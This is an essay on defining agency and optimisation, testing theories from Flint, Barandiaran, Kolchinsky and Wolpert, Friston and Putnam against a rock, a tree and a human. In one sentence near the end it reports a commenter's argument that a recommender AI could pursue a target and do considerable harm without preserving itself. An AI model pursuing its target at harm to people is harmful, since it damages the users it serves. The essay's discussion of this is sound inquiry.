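In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances, or *perturbations*. This definition also includes the marble, which in Flint's version is a ball in a valley. The system includes everything involved, so a building project's system contains the builders, the bricks and the site. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again.

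One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), which is zero when x² = 2. From an estimate of 1 it goes to 1.004 and keeps rising towards the root. If someone changes the estimate to 3 partway through, the next value is 2.916 and the estimates fall towards the root. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

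The program reaches the positive root from every first estimate between 0 and about 15.8, so it is an optimising system. Flint says that the first estimate can be any number, but negative estimates close to zero lead to the negative root, and an estimate of 30 leads to about −78, then to about 1,800, and the values keep growing. The program's basin therefore has an edge, as Flint stresses elsewhere that all basins do. He says that a system "dies" when it goes over the edge.

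His verdicts on four other systems show how the definition works.

| System | Basin considered | Target | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | Yes, weakly |
| Satellite | Orbits near the present one | The present orbit | No, a push changes the orbit for good |
| Bottle of water with a cap | All the water inside | All the water inside | No, the target is no smaller than the basin |
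| Ground with a tree | Any living tree, from seed upwards | A tree of maximum size | Yes |

Whether the satellite counts as an optimising system depends on the target. A reader of the essay pointed out that thin air gradually slows a satellite in a low orbit, so it tends towards becoming burnt debris on the ground. With that target, it is like the ball in the valley. If it has thrusters that correct its course, it is an optimising system with its orbit as the target.

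Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, proposed the bottle cap as a problem for earlier definitions of an optimiser. A cap keeps water molecules in a small part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so a definition based only on how special the outcome is might count the cap as an optimiser. Flint replies that the water stays where it was, and that a molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to go back in.

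The same reader objected that the first half of this reply depends on choosing a small basin. We could instead widen the basin to include states with water anywhere in a sealed room. An ordinary cap still fails the test, because the water outside does not collect in the bottle. A special cap that let molecules in but never out would pass, though it would need a power source to avoid breaking the second law of thermodynamics. The objection improves the test, because the result now depends on the system's behaviour rather than our choice of basin.

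Flint compares the capped bottle to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together. If someone chips the rock, the chips don't return and no new rock grows in their place. Flint contrasts both with a tree in a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, that has fertile soil and suitable air. Very few arrangements of the atoms in that region contain a tree, and fewer contain one that has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. Yet a seed, a sapling and a half-grown tree all tend towards that state. If someone moves the soil, strips some leaves or cuts off a branch, the tree will grow into a different shape but still approach its maximum size. It may even sprout a new trunk after someone fells it at the base.

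### What "smaller" means

The second law of thermodynamics seems to rule out optimising systems. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's large-scale condition, and in a closed system it almost never falls. A closed system therefore can't move from a larger set of microscopic arrangements to a much smaller one. A critic of Flint's definition gave the example of a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed chamber. Growth releases heat, so the atoms can be arranged in far more ways after the mushroom has grown than before.

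Flint acknowledges that any sealed system will eventually decay, and suggests assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. A time limit does not help with the mushroom, because entropy rises while the mushroom is growing. An outside source of power helps more, at least if heat can also leave, but then the system is no longer closed.

Another solution is to count only some features of the system. If a ball could start at any of 100 places in a valley and always ends up at the same one, the number of possible positions falls from 100 to 1. Friction also warms the ground, which increases the number of possible molecular arrangements, but this solution doesn't count those. The drawback is that someone has to choose which features to count.

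If somebody warms a beach rock by a fire or cools it in a stream, then puts it back, it returns to the temperature of its surroundings. Many starting temperatures lead to one final temperature, so by this measure the rock is an optimising system. A theorist can avoid this result by counting molecular arrangements, because the great majority of them have an even temperature and the target is no longer small. But this also excludes the mushroom in its chamber. To exclude the rock and keep the mushroom, the theorist must count size and shape but not temperature, and must justify that choice without relying on knowing which one is alive.

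The amount of shrinkage is no better a measure of agency. A program that sets an 8-bit number to zero reduces 256 possible states to one. With a 64-bit number, it reduces about 18 billion billion states to one, though the task is hardly more impressive.

Other readers objected that some optimisers don't approach their answers gradually. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and get x = 3 directly. No estimate moves towards 3, and overwriting a number halfway through would probably ruin the answer. This is a good objection to Flint's definition as an account of optimisation in general. It matters less for agency, because a woman who worked out the best route in a single step would still show persistence when she walked it.

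Some goals also have no final state. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster, so she has no target set to reach. The theorist could instead rank states and ask whether the system keeps moving to higher-ranked ones. But unless the theorist restricts which rankings count, this brings back the trivial utility function.

### From optimising systems to agents

Flint counts only some optimising systems as agents, and the tree is not one of them. His main reason is that it lacks what he calls duality, a division between the part that optimises and the part being optimised. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the optimiser. Knocking the vase aside makes little difference, but cutting one wire in the robot may stop the whole process. The tree has no separate part like the robot. Natural selection produced the tree, but it is not part of the sealed region that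 makes the tree grow. DNA seems a better candidate for the optimiser, but every cell has its own copy, and the copies do nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree.

This explains how a tree differs from a robot, but it is a weak reason to deny that the tree is an agent. A reader replied that the tree still responds to where the light and water are, and drops its leaves before winter. Another argued that a well-designed machine would keep working after losing some of its parts. The better it did this, the less it would resemble Flint's fragile robot, but nobody would call it less of an agent.

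Flint's approach also makes it hard to say which part of an optimising system is the agent. Filan asked whether a man's liver is an optimiser of his income, since he would earn nothing without it. Flint answers that the man and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there is in general no fact about which part does the optimising. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. By the same reasoning, the optimising system that brings milk into the woman's fridge includes the road and the shop, and the definition does not identify her as the agent.

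One reader suggested testing for agency by adding a thing to an environment and seeing what changes. If we add the woman to a town with a shop and an empty fridge, milk ends up in the fridge despite various obstacles. If we add a rock, it doesn't. That seems right, but if we put a bowl under a loose marble, the marble starts returning to one spot, and the bowl is surely not an agent.

Another critic proposed that agency is optimisation plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which of them it is in. This definition would exclude the bowl and include the woman, who can find milk in a city she has never visited. Whether it would include the tree depends on how much trees learn, which is still unknown.

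### Changing the goal but not the mechanism

In another discussion on LessWrong, two commenters disagreed about whether water running downhill is an optimisation process. One thought it lacks "retargetability". If we train a person to have different tastes, she uses the same reasoning to pursue different things. If we change the environment, natural selection sends a population in a new direction by the same mechanism. It is harder to imagine making water flow towards anything other than lower ground.

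The other commenter replied that people can shape the ground as they like, and water will flow to the low point of whatever shape they make. This is true, and an engineer could use it to solve problems, but the engineer has to do the shaping. Flint uses the same word and makes the requirement stricter, asking whether a microscopic change would give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot take the vase to another room, but no comparable change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place.

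Water in a valley fails this stricter test. A pebble on a ridge may determine which of two valleys a trickle enters, but the low points of both valleys were already there.

Flint treats the tree as an intermediate case because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once. But some plants switch between ends in response to a small signal. Cockleburs start to flower when the nights are long enough, and a brief flash of light in the middle of the night can prevent it. The flash changes whether the plant makes flowers or more leaves, while leaving its machinery intact. A shoot that bends towards a lamp's new position is still growing towards light, so moving the lamp doesn't change the shoot's end.

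A human passes easily. If someone phones the woman on her way to the shop and says a child needs collecting from school, she uses the same legs, memory and knowledge of the streets to get there. After hearing a few words, she could take on vastly more new goals than the two or three available to a cocklebur.

Still, agency can't consist only in having a changeable goal. A thermostat meets this requirement more clearly than a tree does, because turning the dial from 19 to 21 degrees changes its target and nothing else. A mother whose concern for her children no argument or drug could alter would also score lower than a man who wants whatever he last heard praised, though she is at least as much an agent. The requirement is more useful as evidence that a system keeps its goal separate from the means of reaching it.

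### What experiments on plants show

Flint's tree grows large from many starting points, but this may only show that growth is hard to stop. Experiments that give plants alternatives are a more demanding test.

In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but in one the level was constant and in the other it varied. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low.

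A theory that biologists developed for foraging animals predicts this. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant needs 5 units of nutrient to survive. If one pot always gives 3 units and the other gives 0 or 6 with equal probability, the plant will die if it relies on the constant pot but has an even chance of surviving if it relies on the variable one. If the constant pot gives 8 units and the other gives 2 or 14, the constant pot is safe and relying on the variable one only adds a risk of death. The peas' growth fits the description "get enough to survive" surprisingly well.

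But it may have a simpler explanation, as Dener and colleagues acknowledged. Nutrients affect growth non-linearly, both in each root and across the plant, and this could produce some of the results without any mechanism that evolved to deal with variability. Suppose 0, 1 and 2 units of nutrient produce 0, 1 and 4 centimetres of root. A pot that alternates between 0 and 2 units then averages 2 centimetres, while a constant pot with 1 unit produces only 1. At higher levels growth might flatten out, so that 8, 9 and 10 units produce 12, 15 and 16 centimetres. A pot that alternates between 8 and 10 units then averages 14 centimetres, while a constant pot with 9 produces 15. The plant appears to switch from seeking risk to avoiding it, although each root responds only to the nutrients around it.

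Gruntman and colleagues (2017), in *Decision-making in plants under competition*, grew creeping cinquefoil among simulated neighbours of different heights and densities. Plants among short, dense neighbours grew upwards the most, which would let them overtop the competition. Among tall, dense neighbours they made leaves with more area for their weight, which helps in shade. Among tall, sparse ones they tended to spread sideways. Different responses served the same end in different conditions, which is Nagel's plasticity. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than a shoot bending towards a lamp, though a fixed rule with a few cases could still produce it.

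Evidence of learning is weaker. In *Learning by association in plants*, Gagliano and colleagues (2016) grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and used a fan to signal which arm the light would come from. They reported that the seedlings later grew toward the arm where the fan had signalled light. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) repeated the experiment with more plants and a blinded analysis, and did not find the effect. Peas have therefore not yet been shown to meet a theory of agency that requires this kind of learning.

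### The dispute over plants

In *Aspects of Plant Intelligence* (2003), the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas argued for defining intelligence broadly, as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime. A plant that changes its growth to suit its neighbours meets this definition, however slowly it does so. An advantage of the definition is that it does not require a brain, which plants lack and which nobody has shown to be necessary for flexible behaviour.

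Taiz and colleagues (2019), in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*, argued that proponents of plant consciousness overlook how complex brains had to become, in both structure and function, before consciousness could appear. They may well be right, but something can correct its course without being conscious, as a torpedo does. Similarly, Bedau says that water is in a plant's interests even though the plant presumably has no attitude to it.

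Flint's test concerns what the tree does now, not where its abilities came from. The tree can therefore pass even if, as the more relevant objection holds, plants merely inherit their agency from natural selection. A critic who wants ancestry to count must also explain why it does not disqualify human hunger, which natural selection also produced.

### How the rock, the tree and the woman compare

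The rock mostly fails this test. It does not return to its place after a push or replace what it loses. It passes only if we track a feature such as its temperature, or put it on a slope where it rolls to the bottom like the ball. In both cases it recovers from very few kinds of disturbance, so a theorist who accepts degrees of agency can place it near zero without mentioning people.

The tree passes for the same reason the waking human does. Both reach similar ends from many starting points, by different means, after many kinds of interference. The tree even does better in some cases, since it may survive being cut off at the base, but the human does better when the obstacle is new. A tree whose roots meet a buried wall can grow around it, but if the soil dries out completely, the tree can't fetch water from the next valley, whereas a thirsty woman can ask a stranger where to find water.

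A theorist who wants to count a human but not a tree as an agent can require learning or a goal that is easy to change, since humans meet either requirement better than trees do. But cinquefoils adjust to their neighbours and cockleburs switch from growing leaves to growing flowers, so the theorist still has to say how much flexibility is enough, and persistence towards an end does not determine that.

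## Boundaries and self-maintenance

Several biologists and philosophers have proposed that agents are systems that maintain themselves. A tree that sprouts from its stump and a woman who goes out for food are both helping to keep themselves in existence. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is not, since it would last just as long on the rim. If they are right, goals don't depend on an observer, because a system that must work to keep existing can do so well or badly whether or not anyone is watching.

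The theory also has to identify which system is acting. Most of the tests so far have assumed that a rock ends at its surface and a woman at her skin. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that the laws of physics are the same in a volume of space that contains a human as in one that doesn't. A theorist who starts from physics therefore has to identify individual things before asking which of them are agents.

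### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) objects that most definitions of an agent rely on undefined words such as "action", "perception" and "goal", and proposes three conditions instead. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be a source of activity in them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity according to norms (normativity).

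It is hard to say what makes something an individual because an observer can treat any collection of things as one system. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but Barandiaran and colleagues think an observer still has to decide what belongs to it. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own identity.

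The regress shows at most that some individuals don't depend on observers. A rock could be one of them, because the bonds inside it are much stronger than those holding it to the ground. A better way to distinguish a tree from a rock is by how its boundary arises. A tree's living cells produce bark, and the bark keeps those cells from drying out, so they can keep producing it. Nothing in a rock produces its surface, and if somebody splits the rock, the two halves have surfaces as good as the old one. Trees can be hard to count, since a whole grove of aspens may grow from one set of roots, but something in the grove is maintaining a boundary whether it is one tree or hundreds.

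A theorist might explain asymmetry by saying that an agent gathers and directs the energy for what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues find this inadequate for gliding birds, which were also a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour. The energy criterion is also too generous, because radioactive elements inside a granite boulder heat it, so it warms its surroundings with its own energy. Another approach is to look for changes inside a system that regularly precede changes in its relation to the environment, but the statistical methods for this rely on assumptions that complex systems may not meet.

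Barandiaran and colleagues' underlying idea is that an agent regulates its own exchanges with its surroundings. A tree does this when it opens the pores in its leaves to take in carbon dioxide and closes them when water is short. A boulder does not regulate its heat loss, which depends on the difference in temperature between it and its surroundings.

The third condition helps with one of their puzzle cases, the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease. The tremor starts inside her and uses her energy, but she doesn't seem to be doing it. A natural explanation is that no norm applies to the tremor. On their final definition, an agent helps sustain itself by adapting its exchanges with the environment, so its activity can be judged by whether it helps the agent survive. If a tree's pores stick open in a drought, an activity that was keeping the tree alive has failed. Nothing comparable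 fails when frost splits a rock, because no activity was keeping the rock whole.

This account partly supplies the theory of value that Bedau needed to explain why water is good for a plant but not for a whirlpool. It also allows for mistakes, which Nesov pointed out are impossible for a planet that always "should" go where gravity takes it. A critic can still ask why a process that continues should count as succeeding. The only answer seems to be that the activities that make up the process keep one another going, and some people will think that isn't enough to create a norm.

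The word "adapts" in this definition excludes a candle flame, which partly sustains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but burns the same way whether the wax is plentiful or nearly gone. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even protocells, simple chemical precursors of living cells, can be agents. So the definition doesn't contain a stand-in for "human" or even for "living".

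*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) compares energies to support the view that agents need their own kind of explanation. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound and can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing them there would take 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ joules. The gap alone proves little, since a nudge can also send a boulder off a ledge. But while the boulder can only fall, a different word would have sent the people somewhere else.

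### Measuring what information is worth

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) makes the idea of self-maintenance quantitative. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system needs about its environment to maintain its own existence. On this account, a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

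The calculation starts with *viability*, a measure of how well the system keeps itself in existence over a stated time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy. If p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the period, then

V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The entropy S is 0 bits if the final state is certain, and 10 bits if the system is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states. Entropy is a sensible measure because living things occupy a tiny share of the states open to their matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium. If the probability is spread widely, the system is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

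The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment. Suppose p(x₀, y₀) is the joint probability of their starting states. The scrambled version is p(x₀)p(y₀), which keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random. The theorist then lets both versions run and measures the loss:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = S(scrambled) − S(actual).

For example, suppose a jay has hidden its winter food in one of two trees, with equal probability, and its brain state matches the right tree. A jay that finds its food ends the year in a single "alive" state, and one that doesn't ends it in one of 1,024 equally likely states of decay. Normally the jay finds its food every time, so the final entropy is 0. If we scramble the match between brain state and tree, the jay goes to the wrong tree half the time. The alive state then has a probability of 1/2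 and each decayed state 1/2,048, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 11 = 6 bits. The jay's one bit of information about the tree is therefore worth 6 bits of viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss three cases without giving figures. Swapping the fields that rocks lie in would hardly change how many crumble to dust over a year, so the rocks' information is worth very little. A hurricane, unlike a rock, lasts only while energy flows through it from warm ocean to cold air. But over an hour it would do about as well above another patch of warm ocean, so its information is also worth little. Birds that store food for the winter would often die if moved to a random forest, so their information is worth a lot.

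This explains how lasting a long time differs from maintaining oneself. The rock may well last the longest of the three, but how long it lasts doesn't depend on any match between its state and its surroundings.

Only some correlations matter for survival, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also look for the smallest amount of information that fully preserves viability. In their simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows exactly which one contains food, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle locations, so it only needs to distinguish "left end", "right end" and "near". That takes 1.37 bits, which is its amount of semantic information. Scrambling all of the agent's information lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits after five steps. In a variation, the agent moves away from food, and its information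 has a negative value.

A rock can do better on this test than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example suggests. Suppose half the rocks in a survey are rock salt in deserts and half are granite in rainy hills. Pairing rocks and places at random puts half the salt in the rain, where it dissolves. If dissolved salt also has 1,024 equally likely states, the final entropy rises from 1 bit to 4, so the rocks' one bit of "information" is worth 3 bits of viability, even though no rock has done anything.

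Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure avoids this result. It scrambles the environment's influence on the system over time, rather than the starting arrangement. They quantify this influence by how much the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next state based on the system's own present state. Salt in a desert stays whole, and knowing that it is in a desert adds nothing to the prediction, so it scores zero. A bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims towards it scores well. So should a tree, because its pores would open and close at the wrong times if they no longer responded to the weather.

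The theorist has to choose the system, the period and the starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing those that maximise semantic information, which might one day allow an automatic search for agents. With the first measure, that search could well identify salt in deserts as an agent.

### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

Another family of theories begins with a statistical boundary. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once their values are known. A small causal graph shows one for a rock:

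air → surface → core

Suppose the air is equally likely to be warm or cool, the surface matches the air with probability 0.9, and the core matches the surface with probability 0.9. If we know only that the air is warm, the probability that the core is warm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If we know that the surface is warm, the probability is 0.9, and learning whether the air is warm doesn't change it, so the surface is a blanket between the air and the core.

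The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* concerns what must be true of anything with a boundary of this kind. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* that the inside of such a thing will look as if it is drawing inferences about the outside. In the example, when the surface is warm, the core is most likely warm too, and the air is warm with probability 0.9. A theorist can therefore take a warm core to encode the "belief" that the air is warm with probability 0.9, and a cool core to encode a probability of 0.1. Friston and colleagues use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution.

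*Variational free energy* measures how bad a state is by this standard. In a simplified form,

F = D(q, p) − ln p(state of the system),

where q is the encoded belief, p is the correct distribution given the blanket, and D measures the difference between them, which is zero if they are equal. If the surface is warm, a warm core gives F = 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, while a cool core gives F = 1.8 + 3.0 = 4.8. The core is therefore most likely to be in the state with the lower free energy. Friston and colleagues prove a similar result for whole paths through time, under certain conditions.

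Nesov's objection still applies to this quantity, although it is not the thermodynamic free energy that Barta mentioned in the dispute about the planet. The rock's core minimises free energy because the theorist has assigned the correct belief to whichever state is most likely. Friston and colleagues describe the proof as "straightforward by construction". Similarly, the trivial utility function fits the rock because somebody wrote it to fit.

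The theory treats preferences in much the same way. It ranks a sensory path lower the less probable it is, so a system "prefers" the experiences that are characteristic of it. This is reasonable for a healthy animal, which usually has a normal temperature and enough to eat. It works badly for a prisoner in a locked cell, because he is most likely to see the cell wall but would much rather see something else.

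### Kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues know that a boundary is not enough for agency. They call anything that meets their definition a *particle*, whatever its size, and divide the states of the world into four groups. External states lie outside the particle, internal states lie inside, and the blanket between them consists of sensory and active states. Internal and external states cannot directly influence each other.

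| States | What can influence them directly |
|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states |
| Active | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states |

They then define several kinds of particle.

| Kind | Definition |
|---|---|
| Inert | Has no active states |
| Active | Has active states |
| Dissipative | Random fluctuations affect its states |
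| Conservative | Active, with negligible random fluctuations |
| Ordinary | Its active states directly influence its internal states |
| Strange | Conservative, and its active states do not directly influence its internal states |

An inert particle may have internal states that track the outside world, but those states can't affect anything beyond the blanket. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. Because no one could observe whether it was minimising free energy, they restrict claims about minds to active particles. They say this restriction rules out panpsychism (the view that everything has a mind). Conservative particles look as if they are seeking preferred sensations and trying to reduce their uncertainty. Strange particles also look as if they are inferring their own actions, because those actions affect their internal states only through the senses.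 Friston and colleagues think strange particles may be suitable for describing agents.

They don't classify a rock, but applying their definitions to one is instructive. In the three-part graph, the air affects the surface and the surface affects the core, and nothing flows back. The surface is purely sensory, so the rock is inert. But a real core also warms the surface. A more accurate model divides the outside of the rock into two layers:

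air ⇄ outer layer ⇄ second layer ⇄ core

The outer layer now meets the definition of sensory states, because the air influences it directly and the core does not. The second layer meets the definition of active states, because the core influences it directly and the air does not. So if the rock counts as a particle, it is an active one. It is probably also conservative, since Friston and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations average out in all large objects. The rock therefore belongs to a group that supposedly looks purposeful, although it is only exchanging heat.

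The last distinction does exclude the rock. In a strange particle, sensory states influence internal states, but internal states do not directly influence sensory ones. Any two parts of a rock that are in contact affect each other's temperature, so no division of the rock into layers produces the one-way connections that the definition requires.

In a thermostat with a heater, the thermometer affects the switch, the switch affects the heater, and the heater affects the thermometer only by warming the room. A woman's eyes, brain and muscles form a similar but much more complicated loop. On this account, she differs from a rock in the pattern of influences between her parts, a criterion that doesn't depend on resemblance to humans. But the criterion also includes the thermostat, which does nothing to maintain itself.

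### A cubic metre of rock and a black hole

Commenters on LessWrong also applied the idea of Markov blankets to the example of a rock. One proposed that an agent is first of all a blanket that persists, and that the test is whether it can maintain its boundary when the environment disrupts it. Another said he usually checks a definition by asking whether it would count a black hole as an agent, and he suspected that this one would.

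The defender answered that a cubic metre of rock has a boundary but no interior. A push on the surface travels through the whole rock, and cutting off a layer exposes only more rock. A living thing usually dies if it loses its surface. In his view, agents have to be "squishy", with parts that can vary independently but still hold together. The parts of a crystal can't vary enough, and those of a gas don't hold together. The critic replied that a theorist can still draw a Markov blanket round the rock's surface, and that the inside will be independent of the outside given that surface.

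The defender's answer would be correct for a perfectly rigid rock, since the position and orientation of one piece would fix those of all the others, but it doesn't work for a real rock. Heat takes hours to travel between the middle and the surface of a boulder a metre across, so the core can still be warm after the surface has cooled. The critic was right that this core has states of its own. The remark about cutting off a layer is more useful, but it concerns what the boundary does for the inside, not whether there is a boundary. The same question applies to the tree's bark.

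The defender was unsure about black holes and speculated that one might be an agent that acts only internally. The critic noted that black holes also tend to pass related tests, such as those that define agency as optimisation or compression. But black holes seem to fail the tests of self-maintenance. A black hole does not adjust its exchanges with its surroundings to preserve itself, and it would last about as long in a different part of the galaxy, so scrambling would have little effect on its survival. It persists in roughly the way a rock does, though through much stronger forces.

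The defender also claimed that anything that persists as an agent must be able to observe its environment and learn about it. He was asked for a proof and gave an intuitive argument and some papers. A sceptic replied that bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment might eventually lose all their means of sensing it, but would still regulate their internal chemistry and reproduce. If that is possible, self-maintenance doesn't require information about the environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test could then give such a bacterium a low score, even though it meets at least part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

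### Boundaries in models and in the world

The rock changed from inert to active when the modeller added an arrow and a layer. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) criticise this kind of reasoning in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that shows which variables the modeller can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets cannot establish a Friston blanket without extra philosophical premises.

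A Markov blanket need not be the physical boundary of a thing. For example, if the season affects whether a street is wet only by affecting whether it rains, then rain is a Markov blanket between the season and the wetness of the street.

Friston and colleagues defend their approach in two ways. First, they say they have only a probabilistic description to start from, so they can separate a thing from its boundary only by statistical independence. This may be true within their theory, but it is a reason to add something to the description rather than to treat every blanket as a boundary. Second, they claim only that internal states *look as if* they infer external ones, since nobody can observe the internal states directly. This makes the theory easier to defend, but showing that things look like agents under some description is not much help in finding out which things are agents.

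It is also hard to use blankets to follow a thing through time. Biehl points out that a theorist who finds boundaries separately at each moment must then match them up, which usually fails when similar things collide. He proposes looking for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Organisms fit this well, because half a rabbit is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also fit, and Biehl accepts that they are entities but not agents. A theorist could use his measure to find candidates for agency, but would need a separate rule to decide which of them are agents.

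### Agents that act against their own survival

Agency cannot consist in self-preservation, because an agent can pursue a goal that endangers or destroys it. A mother who runs into a burning house to fetch her child risks her life, but she is clearly pursuing a goal. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and the torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues regarded as purposeful destroys itself when it hits its target.

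Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory can partly accommodate the mother. Her knowledge of the house has negative *value* because it helps her reach the fire. But their *amount* of semantic information includes any information that affects survival, for better or worse, so by that measure she still has a good deal of it. They leave open which measure is best for identifying agents, and her case is a reason to prefer the amount.

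Harmless goals are a greater difficulty for the theory, because much of what people do has no effect on their survival. If the woman who has run out of milk spends her evening choosing between two novels, she uses a lot of information about their authors and plots, but none of it affects how long she lives. The theory therefore classes that information as meaningless, along with any other correlation that could be scrambled without affecting her survival.

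A defender could say that a person must constantly maintain her habits, projects and relationships as well as her body, and that the mother may preserve what matters most to her by entering the house. Barandiaran seems to want a view like this, since he traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. The danger is that anything a person does could then count as self-maintenance. If the mother had stayed outside, the defender could say that she was maintaining her identity as a cautious woman. To avoid this, the theory needs a way to determine which habits and commitments are part of a person before she acts, and by the same test a rock must have none.

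Self-maintenance seems more likely to be common among agents than to be required for agency. Anything that acts on goals but neglects its own upkeep tends not to last unless somebody else looks after it, so most of the agents we meet are good at staying alive. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that an AI system that recommends content could pursue a target and do considerable harm without any tendency to preserve itself, because people keep it running. The defender of Markov blankets replied that such a system is a powerful tool and not an agent. The word "agent" can be defined that way, but the reply assumes that agents must maintain themselves, which is the claim in dispute.

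### Trees and humans on the same side

Under this condition, a rock is not an agent because it doesn't produce its boundary, adjust its exchanges with its surroundings or depend on information about them. A tree and a waking human do all three. The condition separates them from the rock by how each system persists, so the theorist doesn't have to know in advance which of them is a person. This improves on using Markov blankets alone, since a rock has those too.

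Some critics object to grouping trees with humans as agents. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports a dispute over biological agency. The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program" and that it either renames familiar facts or invokes a mysterious power. DiFrisco regards agency as a psychological concept and thinks no one can test whether organisms devise their own goals unless the organisms can report on their mental states. Sultan answered that her notion implies no conscious desire or intention and that biologists can test for it.

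DiFrisco and Gawne are right that "it did this because of its agency" explains nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test is less vulnerable to this objection because it specifies what to change and what to measure. DiFrisco's own requirement would certainly separate people from trees, but as far as we know, only humans can meet it. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, distinguishes organisms that really are agents from those that merely behave as if they were. The article suggests the difference might lie in an ability to reflect on one's options and their likely results. Self-maintenance doesn't supply that ability, so a theorist who wants to exclude trees has to look for it inside the system.

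## Looking inside for a computation that compares options

The woman who has run out of milk can buy powdered milk at the corner or walk to a distant shop that may have fresh. She considers both options before she leaves, then takes the one she prefers. In the 2009 exchange, one commenter defined agency by this process, describing an agent as an algorithm that takes an input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. The commenter called an agent consequentialist if it also predicts what each output would lead to.

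Under this definition, an agent "could" take any option it considers while deciding, and "should" take the one its preferences rank highest. The woman could walk to the distant shop because her brain evaluates that option, even if its state already guarantees that she will reject it. A planet has no options in this sense, because nothing in it evaluates a different orbit. The same seems true of a rock or a tree, so the definition appears to exclude them without mentioning people.

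Nesov objected that people are made of meat, and the definition doesn't explain how to decide that the meat runs this algorithm and the rock does not. The commenter thought the meat clearly runs it, and asked whether Nesov disputed that. Nesov replied that his concern was mainly that he knew of no way to make the judgement precise.

### Putnam's argument about ordinary objects

Philosophers had already been arguing about this problem for two decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs Putnam's argument and replies to it.

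Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 can be divided into seven one-minute stages, s₁ to s₇. Radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, and no two stages share a state. If a is defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the machine's sequence ABABABA.

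Somebody could apply the same method to the choice of milk by labeling the rock's first minute "powdered milk is worth 6", its second "the walk is worth 5" and its third "choose powdered milk". If matching labels are enough, the rock has compared two options and picked the better one.

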